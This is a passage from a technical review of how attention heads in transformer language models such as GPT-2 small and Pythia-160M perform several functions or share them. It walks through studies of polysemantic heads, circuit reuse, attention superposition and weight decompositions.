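In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues applied PEAP to larger models, studying how five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters rate texts from 1 to 5. They avoided the alignment problem by pairing prompts with the same number of tokens. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges in an altered run recovered nearly all the difference in the expected rating, while restoring random edges recovered almost none. For Gemma-3-12B, however, recovery stayed near zero on two of the five tasks.

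Feldhus and colleagues also identified the components that the models use for both ratings and yes-or-no style judgments. In three of the five models, these shared components consist of two to eight MLPs and no attention heads.

Searches without positions remain common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found on different groups of inputs, and it includes or excludes each edge at all positions together. As a check, the paper measures how similar the groups' edge scores are, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity is 0.948 to 0.987 when scores are first added over positions and 0.949 to 0.982 when positions stay separate. The paper doesn't conclude from this that positions hardly matter, because positive and negative scores can cancel when added. It leaves a position-aware search to future work, so two groups could use the same edge at different places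 in the text and their circuits would still look identical.

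## Heads that perform several functions

In the docstring circuit, head 1.4 acts as a fuzzy previous-token head at a comma and as an induction head at "param". Researchers call a head polysemantic when it performs different functions in different contexts. Such a head still counts as one head, even if a task uses only a small part of what it does. Polysemantic heads seem to be common in GPT-2 small, but estimates of how common depend on what researchers accept as a single function.

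### How one set of weights can do several jobs

A head's attention scores come from its matrix $W_{QK}$. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Applied to $W_{QK}$, it turns the score (before scaling) into

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

There are at most 64 pieces, because a head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions. Each piece has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ that it reads at the current position, and a direction $v_k$ that it reads at the earlier one. If the current token's stream has no component along $u_k$, the piece adds nothing to any score, so the current token determines which pieces are active.

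Suppose one piece of a head multiplies "the current token is a comma" by "the earlier token is recent", and another multiplies "the current token is 'param'" by "the earlier token came after 'param'". The head then attends from a comma to recent tokens, and from "param" to whatever followed an earlier "param". Head 1.4 behaves much like this, although the researchers who studied it couldn't work out how it switches between the two behaviors.

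The OV circuit splits in the same way. Each piece reads one direction at the attended token and writes another into the residual stream, so a head can respond differently to a name than to a digit.

The parts of a head that perform different functions aren't fully independent. The head adds their attention scores before the softmax, so it has only one attention pattern at each position. If two functions need different tokens at the same position, they have to split attention weights that sum to 1. A head can therefore combine functions more easily if the model needs them in different contexts.

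### Head 1.4 on ordinary text and code

Researchers, including the two who found the docstring circuit, later ran the same four-layer model on 5,000 samples of web text and code from its training data. This produced about 5 million rows of attention, each showing how head 1.4 distributes its attention from one token. They automatically assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention. The head most often attended to the last few tokens. The next most common behaviour was inactivity, in which the head attends only to the markers at the start and end of a text.

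The third-largest group was rows that fitted none of the defined behaviours, but many of them showed a consistent pattern. When the current token started a new line indented by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unclassified. The researchers believe that in most of these rows the head attends to an earlier line with a larger indent.

They then wrote prompts that bring out three of the behaviours and, at one position at a time, forced the head to attend only to the start token. The table shows the effect at the position where each behaviour occurs.

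| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, normal → ablated | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indent | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect, so each behaviour matters at one particular token. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the head in all three ways. It doesn't measure how often the model depends on each one, because the researchers built the prompts to produce these behaviours.

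The model has only 32 heads and no MLPs, and the researchers suggest that it uses one head for many purposes to save parameters. GPT-2 small, with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, might have less need to do so.

### What the heads of GPT-2 small write

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a much larger set that it learns. Ideally each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "the current sentence is a question".

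The researchers trained one autoencoder for each layer, on the outputs of its 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore consists of 12 parts, one for each head. They used the length of a part to estimate how much of feature $i$ comes from head $k$:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Researchers read examples of text that activate the ten features with the highest share for each head. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 heads, or 90%, had unrelated features among the ten, which suggests that these heads perform at least two functions.

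This estimate could be too high or too low. A head's main function may fill all ten places and hide a less prominent one, so Kissane and colleagues call the 14 heads only candidates for having a single function. But the features of some other heads may share a pattern that whoever examined them missed. Some features are also hard to interpret. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret between 60% and 97%, depending on the layer.

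Their notes on individual heads include several from Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The two descriptions often differ:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Main features on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token head | The word "of" (the top six features) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | Repeated tokens (eight of ten features) |
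| 4.11 | Previous-token head | The previous token (all ten features) |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition head | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completions that follow a capital letter |

Heads 3.0, 4.11 and 9.9 do roughly what their IOI labels suggest. For the other four, the label describes a small part of what the head does, or a special case of something broader. Wang and colleagues only claimed to describe what the heads do on IOI, so their labels can still be right for that task.

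Head 10.2, another backup name mover, had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web links that begin "pic.twitter.com/". Kissane and colleagues checked this head without an autoencoder by building a set of prompts for each task and ablating the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets, ablating 10.2 changed the model's prediction error more than ablating any other head in the layer. Copying a digit and copying a name might be the same function, but completing a link looks like a different one.

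A head can even seem to have two functions within a single task. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry information about the position of the repeated name, but did not establish what that information was. Kissane and colleagues found that it is mostly whether the name came before or after "and". They replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with different names and added filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of deleting the layers' outputs. Outputs from sentences that differed from the original only in having "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

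They then traced how S-inhibition head 8.6 uses this information to steer name mover 9.9. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it reduces 9.9's attention to the name after "and", which is John. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", it increases attention to the name after "and", which is Mary. We could count these as two functions, suppressing the wrong name and promoting the right one, or as one function, passing on which side of "and" the repeated name appeared. Both descriptions fit, so the number of functions depends partly on the wording.

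### Several directions inside one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for functions in the weights themselves. They applied the singular value decomposition to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to the two matrices of every MLP. They gave each piece a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which scales the piece's strength, and trained the masks for one task at a time to minimise

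$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

Here $p$ is the full model's prediction and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the masked model's. The KL divergence penalises changes in the predictions, and the sum penalises keeping pieces.

On IOI, only about 9% of the directions kept a mask value above 0.01, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. For choosing between "he" and "she", 3% were enough, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. So each task uses a small part of the available directions, though the reduction lowers accuracy somewhat.

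They then examined name mover 9.6 on IOI sentences and described three pieces of its QK half, numbered by strength:

| Piece | Mask value | Effect on attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | Strongly favours the start of the text |
| 7 | 0.64 | Favours names (+3.52 on average) over verbs (−4.44) |
| 28 | 0.97 | Favours names, especially when they first appear |

Their conclusion that the head performs several independent computations is too strong for these data, because the three pieces contribute to the same attention scores on the same sentences. Two of the pieces favour names, and heads often attend to the start of a text when they have nothing to copy. Together, the three could form one function, "attend to names if there are any". To show that a head is polysemantic in the usual sense, researchers would have to find pieces that matter in different contexts, as with head 1.4.

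The labels for these pieces are also imprecise. The piece said to detect names gives "and" scores of 2.92 to 3.85 but gives the second "Kevin" in one sentence only 2.07. In head 10.0, one piece favours the right name of the two in 54–59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

Several pieces of a head can also perform the same function. On the greater-than task, five pieces of head 9.1 have the maximum mask value and most often give their highest score to the last two digits of the start year. Counting pieces would make this one function look five times as complicated as it is. The decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions whether or not the model uses them separately, and Ahmad, Joshi and Modi concede that they have no formal justification for treating each direction as a function.

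The researchers have stronger evidence for the pronoun task, where they changed the OV pieces and observed the effect. On prompts about men, they set the gender-related pieces to their average values for women, and 84% of the "he" predictions became "she". The opposite change flipped only 5% of the "she" predictions. Doubling the strength of the pieces raised these figures to 100% and 67%. The pieces clearly influence the pronoun, but the larger effects required values stronger than the model normally produces. They didn't report a similar test for head 9.6.

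### The same heads in several circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. One is IOI, and the other describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the pencil's colour. The model always names one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

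In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, "John" or "pencil", and late mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in the step between these two. On IOI, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name. On coloured objects, three "content gatherer" heads bring the question to the last token and steer the movers towards the right colour. The IOI circuit also includes a negative mover head, which lowers the score of the wrong name.

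Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of their search and report that 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, are shared. The 32 seems to be the number of different heads in the two circuits together, so IOI has 25 + 4 = 29 and coloured objects has 25 + 3 = 28. For two circuits $A$ and $B$,

$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B| = 29 + 28 - 25 = 32$$

Adding the two circuits' head counts gives 57, almost twice the number of distinct heads. The shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the other, so the overlap percentage depends on which circuit's head count we divide by. The researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

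A head left out of a circuit can still be active on the task. The inhibition heads also respond on the coloured-objects task, but they suppress all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1–3%. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do on IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. A head that helps with one task can therefore slightly hurt another and be left out of the second task's count.

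A mover head that copies "Mary" in one task and "blue" in the other may have just one function, copying whatever it attends to, so this overlap isn't evidence of polysemantic heads.

Merullo and colleagues contrast this overlap with the greater-than circuit, which they say shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. But two of the seven greater-than heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also on Wang and colleagues' list of IOI heads, so the two circuits contain 31 different heads, not 33.

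Heads 5.5 and 6.9, which are induction heads on IOI, may also act as induction heads in the greater-than circuit. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the current token is "17" and the token after its earlier copy is "32". An ordinary induction head would therefore attend to "32", the digits that the greater-than circuit has to move.

The difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5 fits this explanation. Kissane and colleagues studied why models have so many induction heads and found that these two specialise. On random tokens, when only one token had repeated, head 5.5 put about 70% of its attention on the predicted token, and head 5.1 put less than 30% there. When at least two tokens in a row had repeated, head 5.1 put more than 70% there. The researchers also took real text with these longer repeats and changed all but the last repeated token. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted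 token fell from 55% to 5%, while head 5.5's was still 43%.

In the greater-than sentence, the phrase "the year 17" repeats, which should activate both heads. In the IOI sentence, only "John" repeats, which should activate 5.5 alone. As expected, the published greater-than circuit includes both heads, and the IOI circuit includes only 5.5. Nobody designed the studies to test this, but the match suggests that researchers can use a precise description of a head to predict which circuits will include it.

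### Heads with one main function

Head 10.7 is the best-documented case of a head with one main function. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover because it lowers the score of "Mary". Olsson and colleagues identified "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated pattern. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains both behaviours with one mechanism. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its score. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

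To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything from its direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They kept attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From the output for each of these tokens, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They ran this on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and calculated

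$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. For the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, it was 88.1%.

This is much stronger evidence than a label from a single task, because it covers ordinary text and measures how much remains unexplained. Other functions could still account for part of the remaining 23%. A rare function would hardly change the average, even if it mattered a lot for a narrow task. McDougall and colleagues also don't explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly.

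Copy suppression also explains why the negative name movers contribute to self-repair on IOI. Without the three name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to these two heads. A researcher who catalogued heads by narrow task might record name suppression, anti-induction and self-repair as three functions of 10.7, and the head would look polysemantic only because nobody had identified copy suppression as the general rule behind them.

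Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for such rules automatically. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

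where $A$ is the real pattern and $\hat{A}$ the predicted one. Since the attention from each token adds up to 1, an overlap of 0.6 means that the program puts about 75% of the attention in the right places. For GPT-2 small, the average for the best program per head was 0.69 according to the main text and 0.61 according to the appendix, or roughly 82% and 76% of the attention.

The researchers then replaced real attention patterns with the programs' output, starting with the best matches. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads didn't significantly reduce scores on question-answering tests in the models they studied. This result seems to contradict the estimate that 90% of heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic.

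Much of the conflict disappears because many of the programs mainly attend to the first token. In GPT-2 small, deleting heads gave almost the same question-answering scores as replacing them with programs, until about half the heads were removed. Replacement did better than deletion on text prediction at every level tested. This suggests that the programs capture some of what the heads do, but many of the heads they describe best contribute little to the model's output.

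A head with a high overlap can also perform several functions. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 80% of positions and performs three jobs at the rest. A program that always attends to the first token would place at least 80% of the attention correctly and describe none of the jobs. Hayes and colleagues also fitted the programs on simple children's stories, where a head like 1.4 would have no indented code to work on. The programs predict only where a head attends, while the autoencoder study examined what heads write.

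### When a head count is too high or too low

If a head appears in the circuits for two tasks, researchers could remove only the pieces of the head that one task uses and then measure performance on both.

If performance on both tasks drops equally, the tasks probably rely on the same function of the head. Each circuit should then include the head, and a total for the whole model should count it once. The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium would probably show this result, because copying a name and copying a colour seem to require the same weights.

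If only one task suffers, the head contains at least two separable functions. Each task's head count then overstates the computation it uses, because the count includes the entire head when the task uses only part of it. For the whole model, counting this head once understates the number of functions. Head 10.2 might give this result for copying digits and completing links. Researchers could run the test with the masks from *Beyond Components*, after checking that the pieces they remove matter for the first task.

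For all of GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues' estimate gives a rough idea of how far off the count could be. If 14 heads have one function and 130 have at least two, the model has at least

$$14 + 2 \times 130 = 274$$

pairs of a head and a function, compared with 144 heads. The number of different functions could still be well below 274, because several heads can perform the same one. The estimate also depends on the judgement that a head's features are unrelated, and head 10.7 shows how a single rule can connect behaviours that looked separate.

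## Functions spread across several heads

A head can perform several functions, and it can also share a function with other heads. In the greater-than circuit, seven heads carry the same two digits to the last token, and a researcher can recognise that function from the output of one head. A function is harder to recognise when each head writes a mixture and only the sum of several heads' outputs makes sense. Researchers call this attention superposition if the layer also has more functions than heads. Counting heads then reveals little about any one function, because each function is spread over several heads that also serve other functions.

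### Two heads whose sum is clean

Suppose a layer has two functions, one that attends to and copies names and another that attends to and copies dates. Their outputs are $y_{11}$ and $y_{22}$, and the layer should produce $y_{11} + y_{22}$. A head that attends to names but copies with the date function's OV matrix would output $y_{12}$, and a head with the reverse pairing would output $y_{21}$.

The obvious solution is to give each function its own head. But a model could also combine the two attention patterns and the two OV matrices, adding them in head A and subtracting them in head B:

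$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_{11} + y_{12} + y_{21} + y_{22}), \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}(y_{11} - y_{12} - y_{21} + y_{22})$$

The unwanted terms $y_{12}$ and $y_{21}$ cancel in the sum, leaving exactly $y_{11} + y_{22}$. Ablating head B halves both functions and leaves the errors in head A's output uncorrected. A researcher would therefore include both heads in the circuit for names and in the circuit for dates. Adding the two counts gives four, although the layer has two heads and two functions.

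This example isn't superposition, because there are as many heads as functions. In a research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly tried to fit five functions into two heads. They generated random attention patterns and OV matrices for five heads, with most entries zero, and computed what the five would output together. A smaller model then learned how much of each pattern to put into each of its two heads, and used the same proportions to combine the OV matrices. If $m_f$ is the pair of proportions for function $f$, the two heads together write

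$$\sum_{f,\,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, y_{fg}$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the intended functions, and the rest are interference. The interference between two functions is zero only if their pairs of proportions are perpendicular. With two heads, at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a model that keeps all five functions must have some interference.

The trained model spread the five functions over its two heads. The arrangement closely resembled the one in earlier toy models that store more features than they have dimensions. But when the OV matrices had few zeros, the researchers mostly saw no superposition. Superposition is probably more common when the matrices have few nonzero entries because each matrix then affects only a few of the numbers in the output, which limits the damage from interference.

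The experiment shows that superposition can help a model, but its conditions are easier than those in a real transformer. The model receives the attention patterns ready-made and can subtract one from another. A real head computes its own pattern with the softmax function, which never gives a negative weight, so it couldn't produce the pattern of head B above. Anthropic also asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

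### A task that two heads share

In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) trained a one-layer model with two ordinary attention heads and no MLP. Its inputs are sequences of numbers from 0 to 11. When the last number is 0, exactly two of the earlier numbers are from 1 to 4, and the model has to identify that pair. There are ten possible pairs, including repeats such as 3 and 3, and each has its own answer.

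The two heads learned opposite orders of preference. Head 0 attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. Head 1 prefers 1, then 4, then 3, then 2. If the sequence contains a 3 and a 4, head 0 attends to the 3 and head 1 to the 4. Since head 0 would have attended to a 2, its attention to 3 also rules out every pair with a 2 in it. Head 1's attention to 4 likewise rules out every pair with a 1. That leaves each head with three candidates:

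| Pair | Head 0, attending to 3 | Head 1, attending to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Raises | |
| 3 and 3 | Raises | |
| 3 and 4 | Raises | Raises |
| 2 and 4 | | Raises |
| 4 and 4 | | Raises |

Only the right answer gets support from both heads. The model needs both heads on this sequence, but on a sequence with two 1s, head 0 can find the answer alone. Head 0 attends to 1 only when there is no 2, 3 or 4, which leaves 1 and 1 as the only possible pair. So the number of heads that matter changes with the input, even within one simple task.

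Greenspan and Wynroe found that a single head can solve the task if its dimension is at least 4. For example, the head could attend equally to both numbers, and each number could add 3 points to the pair that repeats it and 2 points to every other pair that contains it. With a 3 and a 4, the correct pair gets 4 points and no other pair gets more than 3. With two 3s, the correct pair gets 6 and no other gets more than 4. The trained model's two heads each had a dimension of 5, so either could have solved the task alone, but training divided the work between them.

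It is doubtful that this counts as superposition. In the discussion below Greenspan and Wynroe's post, a reader objected that interference between heads isn't enough to establish it, and one of the two authors agreed. The author added that two heads with a dimension of 1 also solve the task perfectly, which they considered a less trivial case.

The same reader pointed to an earlier Anthropic experiment as a warning. Anthropic had trained a toy model on patterns of three tokens and believed the model needed more heads than it had. The team later found a simple two-head solution, in which one head predicts an answer and the other subtracts that answer when it is wrong. A function can appear to be spread across several heads only because researchers haven't yet understood the algorithm.

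### Splitting weight matrices instead of heads

Nobody knows in advance which functions a trained language model has learned, so researchers need a way to find units that may span several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this by splitting up the weights of a model they had trained, which has 67 million parameters and four layers. Each layer has six heads with a dimension of 128.

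They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which they call parameter subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction of its output, $U_c$. A layer's query matrix produces the queries of all six heads, so $U_c$ has 768 entries, 128 per head. A subcomponent can therefore change the queries of several heads in response to one signal in the residual stream. Unlike the pieces of a singular value decomposition, subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows.

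Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full). They then multiplied each subcomponent by a value $m_c$ between its importance $g_c$ and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

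The model's predictions should hardly change, whichever permitted values the researchers use. They chose some values at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that damages the predictions most. Further penalties in training favoured using few subcomponents at each token and having each subcomponent matter on few tokens.

Testing combinations matters because two subcomponents may cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the predictions unchanged, so both would look unnecessary, but removing either one alone would cause errors. The stricter test counts both as important. It also discourages subcomponents that fit only a narrow set of inputs and correspond to nothing in the model, because switching them back on for other inputs would spoil the predictions.

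The decomposition produced about 10,000 active subcomponents for the whole model, and an average token needs 205 of them. It is only approximate. The model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random ablations and to 2.94 when the researchers kept only subcomponents with an importance above zero. At 2.94, the model performs about as well as it did after 12% of its training.

Its resistance to adversarial ablation is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, meaning the predictions had collapsed. A critic can fairly say that some of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents still matter, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

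### One interaction in most heads of a layer

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at attention in layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. Its query matrix has 15 active subcomponents and its key matrix has 48. Most of these subcomponents have some weight in every head, and none lies entirely in one head.

The researchers call this only weak evidence that a computation is spread across heads. A subcomponent may have weights in a head without affecting where the head attends. Training also doesn't reward a subcomponent for staying in one head, so we'd expect some spread by default.

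To see what the subcomponents do, the researchers broke down the attention score. For head $h$, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is, before scaling,

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\;\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_{i-j}\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\;(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ mark query and key subcomponents, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that tells the model how far apart the two tokens are. The first and last factors are the same for all six heads. Only the middle factor depends on the head, and it sets how strongly a given pair of subcomponents affects that head at a given distance.

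Query subcomponent q:316 and key subcomponent k:329 have the largest weights in their matrices, and both are important on more than 96% of tokens. Together they direct attention towards nearby tokens in several heads. Their weights are largest in head 1.1, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

Ablating q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no clear effect on this attention. When the researchers subtracted only the contribution of the q:316–k:329 pair from the attention scores of individual prompts, attention to recent tokens again disappeared across heads. These results are much better evidence than the spread of the weights, because they show that one small change to the query matrix affects several heads in the same way.

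All the heads in this layer except 1.4 seem to take part at least weakly in the previous-token function, so a researcher who counts heads would report up to five previous-token heads, or only head 1.1 with a strict threshold. In terms of subcomponents, there is one interaction.

Two other behaviours show that the amount of spread varies:

| Behaviour | Query–key pairs | Heads in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
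| Attending to recent tokens | q:316 with k:329 | Five of six, most strongly 1.1 |
| Attending to earlier punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries | q:316 with k:119 | Almost all, at different distances |
| Attending from "is" or "seems" back to "it" or "there" | q:308 with k:218 and with k:485 | Mainly 1.3, weakly 1.5 |

The last behaviour separates phrases such as "it is" and "there is" from "she is". It lies mostly in one head, so a head count of one or two describes it fairly well. Counting pairs describes it no better, because the two pairs largely overlap. Subcomponent k:218 responds to "it", while k:485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The detector is also crude, and sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

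Like heads, subcomponents can have more than one function. The table lists q:316 twice because it helps the model attend both to recent tokens and to earlier punctuation. Ablating it removes more than one interaction, so the experiment that subtracts a single pair from the scores is the cleaner test.

### The same rule with different content

Counting the attention to recent tokens as one interaction leaves out what the heads copy, which depends on their OV halves. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that layer 1 heads read from and write to. They gave more weight to directions in which the data vary and used random matrices as a baseline.

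The subspaces that the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, whereas copies of the same head would read from nearly the same subspace. Overlap with head 1.1 was near the random level for heads 1.0 and 1.2 and well below it for the others. The subspaces that the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these differences as weak, but they find little sign of redundancy.

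The model may use several heads to move more information than one head could. A head with a dimension of 128 can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, whereas five heads can read up to 640. If so, the layer uses one rule for which positions to attend to but needs several heads to move the information from them, so the count of five isn't simply too high.

The rank-one form also leaves open whether the rule is really shared. Suppose two heads have each learned, independently, to respond to the same direction $v$ in the residual stream, with query vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. Stacking their weights gives

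$$\begin{pmatrix} u_1 v^\top \\ u_2 v^\top \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{pmatrix} v^\top$$

which still has rank one. The decomposition can represent the two heads' rules as a single subcomponent, and has no clear reason to separate them if both matter on the same tokens. The penalty that favours rarely used subcomponents could separate two rules that apply to different texts, but q:316 is important almost everywhere. "One rule spread over five heads" and "the same rule learned five times" may therefore describe the same weights, and then the choice depends on which description is more useful. For predicting what happens when someone edits q:316, the shared description is better. For estimating how much information the layer can move, the number of heads is.

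### How many heads one unit covers

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with a new one made of much smaller units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained such layers to reproduce the outputs of the original ones. Each unit shares its attention pattern with a group of other units, and its OV half can write in only one direction:

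$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_O$$

For Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads in each layer, the method used about 6,000 units per layer and kept only the 64 with the largest $z_i$ at each token. Unlike parameter decomposition, which splits the existing weights, it learns new weights that imitate the layer.

The researchers then worked out how much of each unit's output comes from each original head, and counted the fewest heads that together supply more than 90% of it. About half of the units come from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. That makes an average of at least

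$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 4 \approx 1.9$$

heads per unit. The main text of the paper instead gives the share of units that span several heads as about 25%, which doesn't match the half reported in the appendix. It may refer only to units that draw on two heads, or only to those that draw on three or more. The 90% cut-off matters too, since a lower one would assign more units to a single head.

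One unit in layer 5 performs induction only for the word "you", as when an earlier "thank you" leads the model to expect "you" after the next "thank". The unit draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. But when He and colleagues measured the heads' effects on induction in general, 5.0 scored 4.00 and 5.7 only 0.62. A researcher who counted only heads with high scores would report 5.0 as the induction head and miss 5.7, which contributes about half of the induction for "you".

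The units also split functions that earlier studies treated as one. Other units perform induction for last names, abbreviations or Italian text. In this description, three units in Llama-3.1-8B each carry part of the information about the first number of "36 + 62 =" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

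Researchers partly choose how finely to divide attention. A penalty proposed on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread would split independent three-token patterns into separate heads with rank-one QK and OV parts, but would favour keeping a larger induction mechanism in one head. Induction would then count as one head, whereas it counts as many under Lorsa.

Lorsa's units aren't fully independent either. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 units share the same query and key weights, because performance fell sharply when the researchers gave each unit its own smaller set. Such a group is much like an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. Most units are rarely or never active. The replacement layers also reproduce the original outputs imperfectly, leaving about 11% of the variance unexplained in one comparison. Some of the apparent spread over heads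 could come from these errors.

### What researchers have yet to test in large models

The detailed evidence for interactions that span heads comes from one layer of a four-layer model. He and colleagues trained Lorsa on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, but they counted the heads behind each unit only in Pythia. We therefore don't know whether the extra heads in larger models lead functions to spread over more heads or allow each head to specialise.

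These methods also have difficulty with functions that cross layers. Lorsa replaces one attention layer at a time, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss an interaction spread over several layers. A parameter subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, and although Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents from different matrices, they rarely used it. In the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in one layer and 10.0 is in the next, so describing their queries would take at least two subcomponents even if all three heads follow the same rule.

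The IOI circuit would be a good place to begin, because researchers already know it well. They could decompose the query matrix of layer 9 in GPT-2 small and check whether ablating one subcomponent stops both 9.6 and 9.9 from attending to "Mary". If it does, the next step would be to compare what the two heads read. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, provide a measure for this, based on the angles $\theta_k$ between two subspaces:

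$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_k$$

The overlap score for two heads is 64 when they use the same subspace and 0 when their subspaces are perpendicular. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would average 64²/768, or about 5. Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly used the score to find connections between layers, and they recovered known ones, such as the link from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. For the value matrices of 9.6 and 9.9, a score near 64 would suggest that including both heads in the circuit's size counts one operation twice, while a score near 5 would suggest that the two heads follow the same rule but carry different information.

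## Head counts in models with billions of parameters

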